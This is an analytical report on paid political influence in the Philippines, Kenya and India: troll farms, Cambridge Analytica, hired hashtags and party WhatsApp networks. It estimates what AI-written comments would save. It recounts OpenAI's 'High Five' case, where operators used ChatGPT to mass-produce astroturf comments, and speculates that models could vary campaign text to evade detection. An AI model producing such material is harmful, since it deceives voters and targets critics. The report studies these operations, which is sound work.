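The in-house model was the most common in Ong and Cabañes's research. The best financial evidence concerns Twinmark Media Enterprises, a company that used the clickbait model. Twinmark published celebrity gossip and paid entertainers to share it, then tried political stories around the time of the 2016 election. Former employees told the researchers that stories favouring Duterte drew many more clicks than stories about his rivals. The company therefore published pro-Duterte material for the advertising income, and only later offered its services to politicians. It also paid Mocha Uson, a pro-Duterte influencer who held a government communications post for a time, to share its headlines.

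Twinmark may have earned as much as 400 million pesos over four years, and it paid its writers about 13,000 pesos a month. At the high estimate, its revenue averaged 8.3 million pesos a month, enough to pay about 640 writers, so writers' pay was a small expense unless it employed hundreds of them. Twinmark needed Facebook, which removed 220 of its pages, 73 accounts and 29 Instagram accounts shortly before the 2019 election season.

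### The record from 2016 to 2025

Duterte's campaign had a digital strategist, Nic Gabunada, whom the South China Morning Post called Duterte's "digital mastermind". His role shows that the campaign organised its social media work, but not how much of the abuse from pro-Duterte accounts it paid for. Some of the abuse came from sincere supporters, and Twinmark had its own commercial reasons to join in. Duterte's opponents used similar methods. Ong and Cabañes describe anti-Duterte posts that portrayed him as China's lapdog and shamed Uson for her earlier career as a "sexy star".

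In the second half of 2016 the researchers followed the hashtag campaign #IlibingNa ("allow the burial"), which sought a hero's burial for the former dictator Ferdinand Marcos. A pro-Marcos Facebook page reposted a news clip of Vice-President Leni Robredo with a caption calling her insane. The post drew 28,624 shares and more than a million views. The campaign looked much like those their interviewees had described, but the researchers did not identify a client, and Marcos had many genuine admirers.

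In March 2019, two months before the mid-term elections, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts that it linked to a network organised by Gabunada, President Duterte's former strategist. The finding was Facebook's own and did not establish that Duterte had ordered the work. Ong and Cabañes found that both administration and opposition candidates used click armies that year. The Information Professionals Association's *Why crafty Internet trolls in the Philippines may be coming* describes reporters' visit to a troll farm that worked round the clock for a Senate candidate. Its staff used a spreadsheet to track hundreds of fake accounts, including one for a supposed K-pop fan that mixed political messages with posts about boy bands. The candidate narrowly lost despite having plenty of labour.

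Facebook took down two more networks in 2020. One came from China and had 155 accounts and 130,000 followers, according to *Have you come across pro-China propaganda* (2025), an article by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ). The Chinese network promoted Rodrigo and Sara Duterte and Imee Marcos, the current president's sister, but this does not prove that any of them asked for its support. The other network had links to the Philippine military and police and attacked the communist insurgency, according to *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group that investigates influence operations.

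Paid trolling businesses had no obvious difficulty recruiting before the 2022 presidential election. An opinion article in Rappler described a manager called Tonyo whose ten workers each ran 20 fake accounts. He knew another manager with 80 workers, and both businesses were growing while news organisations laid off staff.

The evidence connecting Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s own campaign to troll farms is thinner than the campaign's reputation suggests. 8List reported that an anonymous man phoned a radio programme the morning after the vote and said he had worked for a "think tank" that ran a campaign for Marcos. He claimed that the trolls bought accounts that were several years old. BBC's *Philippines election* reported that Marcos denied using troll accounts. It also quoted a self-confessed troll who said he had turned down an offer to produce disinformation for a different presidential candidate,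 but the BBC could not verify his claim.

According to the Influence Industry Project, the Marcos and Duterte families had split by the mid-terms of May 2025, and so had the influencers who once promoted both. In April 2025, Senator Francis Tolentino presented what he said were a contract and a cheque for 930,000 pesos from the Chinese embassy to InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, a Manila agency. Garcia (2025) reported in *Sen. Francis Tolentino accuses Chinese Embassy of financing troll farms* that the firm's files listed 330 fake accounts and a team of 11.

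Reuters' *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* (2025) supported much of this with internal documents and interviews with two former employees. Meta removed the accounts that Reuters identified. InfinitUs had earlier denied any "illicit digital activity", and China said it did not interfere in other countries' affairs. The evidence that the embassy paid for fake accounts is strong, but the evidence that the accounts were meant to sway the election is weaker and rests largely on the opinion of Robert Ace Barbers, a congressman whom the accounts had attacked and who was not allowed to stand again.

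### Operation High Five

In the same election season, someone used ChatGPT accounts connected to the marketing company Comm&Sense to do much of this work. OpenAI named the operation "High Five" after its five TikTok channels, many emojis and cheerful tone.

The users first gave ChatGPT social media posts about political events, especially ones involving President Marcos, and asked which themes would suit a reply. They then requested large batches of comments on each theme in English or Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. The comments were usually no more than ten words long, and some called Sara Duterte "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*. The users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the operation, apparently for an existing client and future ones.

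The five TikTok channels started in mid-February 2025 and all posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other accounts added the generated comments. These accounts posted no videos, followed nobody and typically had zero to ten followers. On Facebook, accounts that mostly had no friends commented under reports by mainstream news outlets. These Facebook accounts had probably existed only since December.

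Almost nobody reacted to the operation's thousands of comments, so OpenAI placed it in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale. Its TikTok channels each had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers, and views per video ranged from under 100 to over a million, but fake accounts may have inflated these numbers.

*OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive* (Cabalza, 2025) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts it connected to the firm Comm&Sense. OpenAI did not name the client, and Comm&Sense had not replied to the *Philippine Daily Inquirer* when the article was published. The accounts' comments favoured Marcos, but that does not show that he or his staff paid for them.

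High Five could produce almost unlimited text, but its comments still got little attention. The 2016 post attacking Robredo did far better with a borrowed news clip and one rude caption, because it appeared on a page that Marcos supporters already followed. The comparison is uneven, since the researchers chose a post that had gone viral, while OpenAI described a whole operation. Even so, poor writing probably wasn't why High Five failed, since its commenters had few or no friends or followers to see what they wrote.

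One failure is also weak evidence about paid trolling in general. Clumsy operations are easier to catch, and OpenAI has an interest in reporting that misuse of its product achieved little. A better operation could use a model that anyone can download, and no company could ban it from doing so. High Five's operators seem to have preferred ChatGPT, since they apparently tried several times to return after the ban.

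### What 10,000 comments cost

InfinitUs is the best guide to how much a worker produces. Its internal documents, obtained by Rappler, set each team member a target of 700 to 1,000 comments and shares a month. At that rate, one person would take 10 to about 14 months to produce 10,000 of them. At Don's entry-level wage of 30,000 pesos a month, that work would cost 300,000 to 430,000 pesos.

Workers spend very little of that time writing. If a ten-word comment takes a minute to write, 10,000 of them take 167 hours, or about one working month, which costs 30,000 pesos. Workers spend the other months running the accounts. InfinitUs expected each worker to manage at least 20 fake personas, search Facebook every day for criticism of China and alert colleagues to it.

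AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. A generous allowance of 60 tokens per comment, including each comment's share of the instructions, gives a total of 600,000 tokens. Prices vary widely between models. At an assumed price of 10 dollars per million tokens, the total cost is 6 dollars, or about 360 pesos at 60 pesos to the dollar. At ten times that price, it is only 3,600 pesos.

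| Cost of 10,000 comments, in pesos | Written by people | Written by a model, posted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30,000 | about 360 |
| Posting, monitoring and looking after accounts | 270,000 to 400,000 | 270,000 to 400,000 |
| Total | 300,000 to 430,000 | 270,000 to 400,000 |

The model cuts the cost of writing by about 99 per cent but the total cost by only 7 to 10 per cent. The total saving depends heavily on how fast people work. A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes a paid troll called Sharon, who had a target of 150 shares a day. Someone who posted 150 comments a day for 22 days a month would finish 10,000 in about three months, for about 91,000 pesos. The model would then cut the total cost by about a third.

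Much larger savings would require software to do the posting and monitoring too. A language model could help by choosing which posts to answer and keeping each invented person in character. The limit would then be the number of accounts that survive the platform's checks, and accounts that post automatically may be easier to detect.

### What stays expensive

A new account is cheap but has no audience. In Interaksyon's *Troll farm workers speak out, bare system, earnings*, a self-described troll-farm worker, apparently the man who phoned the radio programme in 2022, said that pages sold for between 2,500 pesos and about a million, depending on their likes and engagement. Influencers in the 2018 study stole one another's accounts, mainly targeting the biggest ones.

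The market still exists now that AI can supply the content. In 2026 DFRLab found a Chinese network commenting on Filipino activists' pages, and concluded that the network probably bought some of its Facebook profiles from a seller on Telegram. A separate domestic network attacked the same activists with AI-generated images. DFRLab linked this network, with moderate confidence, to an army unit or people associated with the unit. At least two of the network's pages had fewer than 200 followers, despite constant promotion by fake profiles.

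Carigma (2025), citing an investigation by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, reports that more than a hundred Facebook pages posing as news organisations spent over 48 million pesos promoting political content between January and March 2025. That money would have paid for more than a million handwritten comments at the high end of the estimate above, but the buyers spent it on advertising to reach an audience. Advertising can expose whoever pays for it. Facebook took down an advertisement by a page connected to the domestic network because it lacked a political label, and DFRLab notes that a correct label would have disclosed the operator's identity.

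Influencers depend on their followers' trust. They lose followers who decide that they are *bayaran*, or paid stooges, so Georgina resisted clients who wanted their slogans in every post. InfinitUs was careless about seeming genuine. One of its invented Filipinos used a stock photograph listed as a "handsome Asian man". Its 330 accounts had 53,322 friends and followers in total, or about 160 each, and some people probably followed several accounts. The Association of Philippines-China Understanding also gave prominent Filipinos embassy-funded awards worth roughly 850 to 3,440 dollars each, according to Reuters. Some recipients were writers and commentators who already had readers. Those who replied to Reuters said either that the awards came with no conditions or that they knew of no payment.

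Politicians hire strategists they know, or ones who can point to successful campaigns for famous brands. Strategists guard these contacts closely. Georgina, who hoped to become a strategist, still depended on one for most of her freelance work. A newcomer can use a language model to write a good pitch, as High Five's operators evidently tried to do, but every competitor can do the same.

Cheap writing would matter more to a small campaign with no agency and few staff, such as one for a town council, and more for long conversations than for ten-word comments. If InfinitUs had wanted to talk privately for ten minutes with each of its 53,322 friends and followers, its team of 11 would have needed about 100 eight-hour days, doing nothing else. Labour was the limit for that kind of persuasion, which may be why the Philippine record contains so little of it.

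## Does targeting work? Consultants and hired influencers in Kenya

A campaign without the staff to talk to every voter can still choose which message each voter sees. Cambridge Analytica, a British company that worked for Donald Trump in 2016, marketed this kind of targeting as a science. It also worked for Uhuru Kenyatta, who won Kenya's presidency in 2013 and kept it in 2017, both times against Raila Odinga. The Conversation's *How the Nigerian and Kenyan media handled Cambridge Analytica* calls African elections a testing ground for tactics that the firm later took to richer markets, but warns that the firm's impact is easy to overstate. The firm's own executives did much of the overstating.

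### What Cambridge Analytica did

Between November 2017 and January 2018, an undercover reporter met the executives at London hotels, posing as a fixer for a rich client who wanted to get candidates elected in Sri Lanka. Channel 4 News' *Revealed* (2018) describes the meetings, where the executives boasted that they had worked in more than 200 elections. When the reporter asked about Kenya, Mark Turnbull, who ran the political division, said the firm had rebranded Kenyatta's party twice, written its manifesto and speeches, and carried out two rounds of 50,000 surveys. In Quartz's transcript, he adds, "we'd stage the whole thing".

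Other evidence supports part of this. Kenyatta's party, Jubilee, admitted hiring an affiliate of the firm but said it was only for branding (*Kenya's ruling party says it hired Cambridge Analytica affiliate for branding*, Africanews, 2018). Current and former employees described the 2017 work to a London charity, and *Texas Media Company Hired By Trump Created Kenyan President's Viral 'Anonymous' Attack* (Privacy International) draws on their accounts. *How Jubilee reaped poll wins from ties with Cambridge Analytica* (Sunday Nation, 2020) adds detail from leaked e-mails and proposals.

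| Turnbull's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Rebranded the party twice | Jubilee admitted hiring an affiliate for branding |
| Two rounds of 50,000 surveys | Company material gives 47,000 interviews for 2013; employees confirmed survey work for 2017 |
| Wrote the manifesto and speeches | The firm's own documents claim the manifesto |
| Staged the whole campaign | An internal e-mail claims everything in 2013 "down to campaign T-shirts"; at least three employees managed the party's website in 2017 |

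The leaked papers include a proposal to charge Jubilee 328 million shillings, about 3.2 million dollars, for the 2017 election. *After Trump, "big data" firm Cambridge Analytica is now working in Kenya* (Bright, 2017) reports that Privacy International had suggested a fee of 6 million dollars. One executive warned a colleague not to discuss the contract with other Kenyans for fear of losing it.

But there is no good evidence that the firm targeted Kenyans individually. It told Bright that it was not compiling profiles of individual voters, and that harvesting data on the American scale was impossible in Kenya. The firm was facing questions about privacy, so it had a strong motive to say this, but its survey also suggests that it was true. If the 47,000 interviews were spread evenly over Kenya's 47 counties, there were 1,000 in each, enough to estimate a county's opinion to within about three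 percentage points. But they would have covered only about one registered voter in 300 and given the firm no specific information about the rest. The firm summarized its findings as the electorate's need for jobs and fear of tribal violence. Kenyan politicians would already have known about that fear, since some 1,100 people had died in the conflict that followed the 2007 election.

Turnbull's account is weak evidence that the firm's work had an effect, because he was trying to win a customer. Britain's Information Commissioner, who seized the firm's computers, found a similar gap between its marketing and its work elsewhere. ICO (2020) reports that the firm relied mainly on widely available software, that it may have exaggerated in advertising 5,000 data points on every American adult, and that its own staff doubted the accuracy of its predictions. The Facebook data passed to the firm, which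 was at the centre of the scandal, covered about 30 million American voters. The inquiry did not test the Kenyan work, but it gives reason to doubt the firm's claims about itself.

The election results do not show whether targeting worked either. In 2013 Kenyatta cleared the 50 per cent needed to avoid a runoff by about 8,400 votes out of 12.3 million. Anything that helped him slightly could have made the difference, and no poll could detect an effect that small. In 2017 the Supreme Court annulled his August victory because of procedural irregularities, and Odinga boycotted the rerun. Raphael Tuju, Jubilee's secretary-general, told the Sunday Nation that candidates win elections and consultants claim the credit in their CVs.

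Three British scholars of African politics, Gabrielle Lynch, Justin Willis and Nic Cheeseman, largely agree with Tuju. In The Conversation's *Claims about Cambridge Analytica's role in Africa*, they point out that the firm also worked for Nigeria's President Goodluck Jonathan, who lost badly in 2015. Kenyan politicians win support by attending funerals, paying school fees and giving to church building funds, and the three scholars argue that no publicity team can make up for failing to do so. Laterza objects in *Cambridge Analytica, African Elections and Western Double Standards* that they play down worrying evidence of meddling. He has a point about accountability, since a foreign firm's secret work for a president deserves investigation even if it changed no votes. But he relies on Turnbull's boast of success, which is too weak as evidence.

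### The Real Raila

In the months before the August 2017 vote, Kenyans who searched Google for election terms saw advertisements for two anonymous websites. One, Uhuru for Us, praised the president. The other, The Real Raila, depicted Odinga as a dangerous racist whose government would "remove whole tribes". One of its videos showed a man running past burning houses in a future Odinga presidency.

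Many Kenyans suspected that Cambridge Analytica had made both sites, but Privacy International traced them to Harris Media, an agency in Austin, Texas, that had worked for Trump. The Real Raila shared an internet address and a visitor-tracking code with known Harris Media sites, and three of the agency's employees had worked on it. The first Twitter follower of Uhuru for Us was Kenyatta's digital media strategist. Harris Media did not reply to questions, and Tuju said he knew nothing about The Real Raila. The technical evidence of who made the sites is strong, but the evidence of who paid for them is more circumstantial, because the sites credited only "young Kenyans" and "concerned Kenyans for peace". Purdon's *Business As Usual?* explains that Kenyan law did not clearly require candidates to put their names on advertisements they had funded.

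Privacy International could not find out how the campaign chose its audience on social media, or whether it used ethnicity. Harris Media had reportedly used Facebook's "lookalike audiences" for the far-right Alternative for Germany. An advertiser uploads a list of people, such as donors or visitors to its website, and Facebook finds other users who resemble them. Google's search advertisements can work without such a list, because the advertiser bids on words and the advertisement appears when somebody types them. A voter who searches for a candidate's name shows interest in him, and the campaign can reach that voter without knowing who they are.

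To check for tailored messages, Lynch, Willis and Cheeseman set up several Facebook profiles with different backgrounds before the election and recorded the political material each received. All the profiles got the same negative message about Odinga. The test could have missed some targeting, because an invented profile would not appear on any list that a campaign uploaded, but it would probably have detected crude targeting by age, place or interests.

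Odinga's rivals had already used this attack in 2007, when they handed out flyers with his head on the body of Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator. Grace Mutung'u, a Kenyan researcher of internet policy, attributed much of the 2017 material's surprising success to WhatsApp and social media, where supporters forwarded it themselves. Forwarding undoes targeting, because a video made for one community soon reaches the people it insults.

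### What targeting adds in experiments

Tailoring is justified only if tailored advertisements persuade people more than the best single advertisement shown to everyone, since any competent campaign could use that instead.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues made this comparison in the United States in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They first tested a set of advertisements on policy issues and used machine learning to predict which would work best on which people. They then randomly assigned new participants to see the advertisement predicted to work best for them, the best one overall, or one picked at random. When all the advertisements were meant to change the same policy attitude, targeting was on average at least 70 per cent more persuasive than the alternatives. This is the best evidence that targeting can work, but the advantage appeared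 mainly on one of the two issues. Matching advertisements to more than one personal characteristic produced no detectable further gain. Targeting helped less when the researchers used it to choose which issue to raise with each person.

A 70 per cent advantage from targeting would add little in most elections. If the best single message moves average opinion by 2 points, the targeted version moves it by 3.4. If a tenth of voters see the targeted version, the extra 1.4 points become 0.14 across the electorate. A shift that small could have mattered in Kenya in 2013, but not in most elections.

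For targeting to work, voters must also differ in what persuades them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found little such difference in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small* (2020). They tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents. The two findings are compatible, because people may have firmer opinions of a famous candidate than of an unfamiliar bill.

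Both of these were survey experiments, whereas Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues studied advertising in a real campaign in *A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment Shows How Digital Advertising Affects Voter Turnout* (2023). For eight months in 2020, an $8.9 million programme showed advertisements against Trump to randomly chosen voters in five American battleground states. It had no detectable effect on overall turnout, though it may have raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump. The study could not observe whom people voted for. It also compared advertising with no advertising, so its results lower expectations for the programme as a whole but do not isolate what targeting contributed.

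Cambridge Analytica made a more ambitious promise, to match messages to people's personalities. The best-known evidence that this works comes from commercial advertising. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017) that matching Facebook advertisements to users' personalities produced up to 50 per cent more purchases. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson replied in 2018 that Facebook's system had helped decide who saw each advertisement. People were therefore not randomly assigned to advertisements, and some of the difference may have come from Facebook showing the advertisements to likely buyers.

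These experiments mostly studied Americans, who choose between the same two parties in every election. Messages could matter more in Kenya, where political alliances change. Kenyatta ran with William Ruto in 2013 and 2017, then backed Odinga against Ruto in 2022. Voters who follow a leader or a regional bloc have to work out what each new alliance means for them.

*Voter Mobilisation and Trust in Electoral Institutions* (Marx, Pons and Suri, 2021) describes the largest messaging experiment in Kenya, which concerned turnout. Before the 2013 election, the electoral commission sent text messages to about two million randomly chosen registered voters. The messages slightly raised turnout but lowered trust in electoral institutions afterwards, possibly because they raised expectations that a badly run election then failed to meet.

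### What a campaign knows about a Kenyan voter

An American campaign can buy a list of voters and add commercial records of what they own and read. One data set the Information Commissioner found had about 500 items on each of 160 million people. Cambridge Analytica had no comparable data in Kenya and had to send interviewers. Its methods could be deceptive. Privacy International's *The Hindsight Files 2020* describes a proposal to do research for an oil company in Turkana, in the north-west, and have interviewers tell local people it was an academic study. It is unclear whether the oil company accepted.

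The Kenyan state, however, holds a great deal of data. Identity cards and compulsory mobile phone registration tie names to addresses and numbers. In Snopes' *Privacy Advocates Criticize Kenyan Government's Hiring Cambridge Analytica* (2017), Mutung'u worried that a governing party might use these records, because "the government owns the data; it does not need to mine it". She described this as a risk and did not show that Jubilee had done it. Parliament did not pass a data protection law until 2019, after both of the firm's campaigns.

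The parties' own membership lists are unreliable. In 2021 many Kenyans checked a government portal and found they were registered as members of parties they had never joined. A campaign that used those lists to find its supporters would have wasted much of its money.

Kenyan campaigns have too little data for elaborate personality profiles, but Tappin and colleagues found that targeting by one characteristic was enough to get the benefit. The obvious choice in Kenya is ethnicity, which a campaign can often guess from a surname or a home county. Campaigns can also reach different groups through radio stations in local languages, and radio was still the main source of political information in 2017, according to Lynch and colleagues. A Kenyan campaign could therefore do the most useful kind of targeting before it had any "big data". But campaigns usually don't test their messages beforehand,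 so they have to guess which message suits which group, and may have little more than a stereotype to go on.

Knowing where supporters live may help a campaign more with turnout than with persuasion. In January 2017 Kenyatta's coalition ran a registration drive in its strongholds that added more than 238,000 voters, 28 times the margin by which he had avoided a runoff in 2013. To target the drive, the coalition needed to know only which areas supported it.

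### Hiring a hashtag

Kenya's local influence industry mostly doesn't use targeting. It sells places on Twitter's trending list, which shows the same few hashtags to users across the country. Each place is valuable because "only a given number of hashtags trend in Kenya in one day," as Odanga Madung told VICE in *Verified Twitter Users in Kenya Are Being Paid to Spread Disinformation*.

Madung and Brian Obilo, a cybersecurity analyst, investigated the trade in *Inside the Shadowy World of Disinformation for Hire in Kenya* (2021). They studied May and June of that year, when Kenyatta and Odinga, by then allies, were promoting constitutional changes known as the Building Bridges Initiative. The researchers interviewed hired influencers and collected tweets under 11 hashtags that supported the changes or attacked their critics.

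A campaign began in a WhatsApp group, where organisers sent out the hashtag, the text and images to post, the tweets to engage with and the people to attack. Participants, some using several accounts, then pasted in the material together at a set time. On 24 June, #KatibaMbichi appeared at about six in the morning and rose to first place. Activity was usually close to zero for days, rose in one sharp burst and then stopped. Participants received payment through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service.

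The researchers write in The Elephant, a Kenyan magazine, that influencers earned 10 to 15 dollars for taking part in three campaigns a day, while supervisors received retainers of up to 500 dollars a month. One influencer said that owners of verified accounts rented them out for a share of the fee. The Mozilla Foundation reports that the owners the researchers reached denied this, but that a source supplied screenshots of such accounts being offered for rent.

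Eight of the 11 hashtags trended. Together, the 11 drew 23,606 tweets and retweets from 3,742 accounts, an average of only about 2,100 posts and 340 accounts per hashtag. Some of those accounts probably belonged to real users who joined in. After the study, Twitter took action against just over 100 accounts, fewer than 3 per cent of the total.

Faking a trend was far cheaper than buying one. Twitter's sales agent in Kenya charged 3,500 dollars a day for a labelled "promoted trend". Influencers told Madung that about 15 people took part in the campaigns linked to CitizenGO, the conservative group based in Spain, for 10 to 15 dollars each. Wages therefore came to 150 to 225 dollars per hashtag, before organisers' fees and account rental. Most of these campaigns ran before the constitutional ones, which paid less. At the lower rate, 15 people would have cost 50 to 75 dollars. Prices rise at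 elections. Madung told Global Voices that in 2017 some vendors got 25 dollars per hashtag per day and ran as many as six hashtags at once.

The buyers are much harder to trace than the workers. Money changes hands several times before it reaches participants, who often know which side they are tweeting for but not who is paying. CitizenGO is a partial exception. The influencers' WhatsApp groups carried its name and branding, its Africa account joined seven of the 11 campaigns, and one trending hashtag celebrated the thirty-third birthday of Ann Kioko, the activist who led its African work. Madung could not confirm that CitizenGO staff were in the groups, and the organisation did not respond to him. It is also hard to class the operation as foreign or local, because Kioko is Kenyan.

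Madung and Obilo found "little evidence that these operations actually sway people's opinions". The constitutional changes failed in the High Court in May 2021 and again on appeal in August, although the campaigns had attacked judges as well as activists. A second study that autumn found two trending hashtags defending Kenyatta after leaked papers revealed his family's offshore holdings. The Mozilla Foundation (2021) says these drew on about 2,000 inauthentic accounts and a fake BBC interview. Neither study measured how many Kenyans changed their opinion of Kenyatta.

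The campaigns did hurt the people they singled out. Jerotich Seii, who opposed the constitutional changes, said she had to spend much of her time proving that she was not a front for someone else. Another activist cut back sharply on Twitter. This kind of targeting is aimed at critics rather than voters, and it can succeed without persuading the public. Clients may also care mainly about getting onto Twitter's trending list. One influencer, who wondered what the job would be without that goal, said, "The main goal is to go trending on Twitter."

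### From TikTok to August 2027

By the 2022 election, some of this material had moved to TikTok, where software picks videos for each user and accounts can be seen without many followers. In *From Dance App to Political Mercenary*, Madung examined 132 misleading or inflammatory videos from 33 accounts. The videos had more than 4 million views in total. One reused a 2017 Real Raila video but replaced Odinga with Ruto as the man who would ruin Kenya. Another, with over 445,000 views, had a caption saying that Ruto hated Kikuyus, the country's largest ethnic group.

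Ruto won anyway, with large majorities in the main Kikuyu counties. The videos may still have had an effect, since he might have won by more without them. Madung had searched for bad content, so his sample cannot show how common it was, and he had no data on who saw the videos or how often. Some videos had far more views than their accounts had followers, which suggests that TikTok's software was spreading them. If so, the platform did the targeting, and the campaign did not need to know anything about its viewers.

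The hashtag #RejectFinanceBill2024 had real public support, unlike those that influencers were hired to promote. In June 2024 young Kenyans used it to organise online against new taxes, and Ruto withdrew the bill a day after protesters broke into parliament. They used AI openly. Kelvin Onkundi, a software engineer, built a chatbot called Finance Bill GPT that explained what the bill would do, and others made mocking pictures of the president. In December unidentified men abducted several government critics, including Billy Mwangi, a student who had shared an apparently AI-generated image of Ruto in a coffin. The police denied involvement, and Mwangi was freed in January 2025.

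Protests returned in June 2025 after Albert Ojwang, a blogger arrested over posts about a senior police officer, died in custody. For *"This Fear, Everyone Is Feeling It"*, Amnesty International (2025) interviewed a man who said he belonged to a team paid to push pro-government hashtags and drown out the protesters' own. The trade that Madung and Obilo described had evidently continued after the removal of the 100 accounts.

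Language models are unlikely to make hired hashtag campaigns much cheaper in Kenya's August 2027 election, because participants were already pasting in text that someone else had written. But the models can reword a brief for every account in English, Swahili or Sheng, the slang of young Nairobi, which would make a campaign harder to recognise, as varied captions already did in India. Researchers could still detect a campaign from its synchronised timing or from insiders willing to share their WhatsApp messages. However, X ended free access to its data in 2023, so fewer Kenyan researchers can afford to look.

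Models also make it easy to produce a separate version of an attack for each community. Lynch and her colleagues found no evidence of such tailoring in 2017, and the American experiments suggest that it makes messages modestly more persuasive at best. The greater danger in Kenya may be that a candidate can promise protection to one group and threaten another in languages that the other side's monitors do not read. Odinga, the target of this material for two decades, died in October 2025, but the 2022 video could be reused against another politician by changing the name and face.

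## Does distribution matter more than content? Party networks in India

The BJP has spent a decade building its own channels in India, whereas Kenyan organisers sell a day's place on a trending list. Some people who have worked on the BJP's campaigns think its channels matter more than the messages they carry. Shivam Shankar Singh, a political consultant who used to work with the party, told Rest of World that "distribution matters more than narrative." If he is right, cheaper content from language models should change Indian campaigns only a little.

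### From Delhi to the polling booth

The WhatsApp network follows the party's hierarchy, from the national office in New Delhi down through state, district and sub-district to the "booth", the few streets or villages that vote at one polling station. Every day the national office sends messages for the lower levels to share. Chetan Singh Bragta, who runs the party's social media in the northern state of Himachal Pradesh, reads them each morning to learn the day's theme. He then holds a half-hour meeting with workers across the state, who tell him what people are talking about locally. Bragta says 80 per cent of the work is planned, some of it months ahead. His team began building groups in 2014 and finished before the 2017 state election. By 2024 it had about 8,000 groups, at least one for each booth.

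In Mandi, the town where an electrician's miscaptioned video spread in ten minutes, an unpaid BJP leader showed Rest of World how people are added to WhatsApp groups. Volunteers collect residents' names and phone numbers, which he keeps in a spreadsheet. He spends three to four hours a day adding people by hand, sometimes more than a hundred at a time, and uses three WhatsApp accounts to avoid the app's spam detection. There are groups for farmers, doctors, traders, former soldiers, women and particular castes. He has linked hundreds of them into "communities", a WhatsApp feature that lets an administrator message many groups at once. A separate team posts the content, and other volunteers look for enthusiastic commenters to recruit.

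Party workers also run what they call third-party groups, which don't carry the BJP's name. One is about keeping Mandi clean. The Mandi leader said these groups are used for jokes, false stories and hate speech that would look bad in an official group, and that a national team e-mails him such material every day. In a fan club for a local BJP politician, an anonymous account forwarded a photograph of Arvind Kejriwal, a rival of Modi's, at Muslim prayers, with a caption calling him a terrorist. Kejriwal is Hindu, and the picture came from a celebration he had attended in 2016. The sender admitted knowing that most of what they shared was untrue. ThePrint, reporting on a state election in Uttar Pradesh, said the appeal of unofficial messages is plausible deniability, since it is hard to sue the party over them.

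Two well-known figures about the BJP's national network come from the *Deccan Herald* newspaper. It reported that the party operates at least 5 million WhatsApp groups, and unnamed party leaders told it that a message from Delhi can reach anywhere in India within 12 minutes. Rest of World repeated both figures without testing them. Five million groups would mean one for every 200 eligible voters. That is plausible given that volunteers in Mandi, a town of 26,000, oversee about 400 groups, or one for every 65 residents. But the groups overlap heavily. Hardeep Singh Raja, a BJP member of Mandi's local governing body, belonged to at least 40 and had 500 unread messages on his phone. The 12-minute figure, if true, measures only how quickly a message arrives, and members like Raja may read it much later.

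The network depends on volunteers, who are hard to keep. Bragta says the party pays nobody in Himachal Pradesh. The Mandi leader says it hands out jobs and contracts instead, and that 30 to 40 per cent of booth volunteers leave because there aren't enough rewards for everyone. Volunteers also do physical work that a language model could not do, even if it wrote every message in the network. To get residents to follow Modi, the Mandi leader said, "We take people's phones in our hands and like pages."

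### What passed through the groups

Digital Witness Lab, a Princeton University research group that worked with Rest of World, studied 20 Mandi groups around 22 January 2024. That day, Modi opened a Hindu temple in Ayodhya on the site of a mosque that rioters destroyed in 1992. Many saw the opening as the start of his re-election campaign. Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024) gives the daily message counts.

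| Type of group | Number of groups | Messages a day, week before | Messages a day, 21 to 23 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official BJP | 10 | 124 | 234 |
| Run by BJP workers without the party's name | 5 | 129 | 255 |
| Community | 5 | 62 | 72 |

Traffic almost doubled in both kinds of BJP group and barely rose in the others. That is good evidence of an organised push, because spontaneous excitement about the temple should have shown up in the community groups too. It also suggests that the network's influence was limited, since the party's extra messages did little to get people posting in other groups.

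The lab labelled 713 messages that users had forwarded at least twice. Just over a third were about the temple. Of these, 14 per cent were hostile to Muslims, compared with 5 per cent of the other messages, and none praised Congress or criticised the BJP. The sample is small and came from one journalist, Srishti Jaswal, who lives in Mandi and joined whatever groups she could find. She looked hard for groups run by other parties, but they either did not exist or had few followers. The lab knew how many members each group had but not how often they looked at it, so it could measure only the potential audience.

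Congress does less of this, partly by choice and partly because it is weaker. Manu Jain, who runs social media for its youth wing, said he sends content to state teams and lets them decide what to do with it. Kiran Garimella, the researcher who collects viral WhatsApp messages, told Rest of World that content favouring Congress or attacking the BJP made up less than 1 per cent of what he found in a village in the eastern state of Jharkhand.

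Yet a party's WhatsApp groups carry much besides propaganda. In *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India*, Chauchard and Garimella coded around 40,000 images from local party threads and found that few were hateful or false and most were not clearly partisan. The largest share consisted of greetings and entertainment. Many images were religious, which may help a Hindu nationalist party indirectly. The good-morning pictures may also keep people in the groups between elections.

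Political content also appears in groups unconnected to parties. Nemani and Garimella's *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* analysed messages that 3,127 people in Uttar Pradesh donated from 4,818 groups between April and September 2024. Only about a tenth of the groups were explicitly political, but politics made up 16 per cent of the content, second to buying and selling at 24 per cent. A language model sorted the messages to produce these shares, and the researchers found it fairly dependable for broad topics but much less so for hate speech or false claims.

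Their results suggest that content matters as well as distribution. About 10 per cent of political videos carried WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" tag, compared with 1 per cent of political text. The source of the content matters too. The researchers matched 2,884 messages to stories from prime-time television news, and 59 per cent of those messages matched stories that favoured the government. The match doesn't show whether stories appeared first on television or on WhatsApp, but it does suggest that the BJP's network can draw on sympathetic television clips that cost the party nothing to make.

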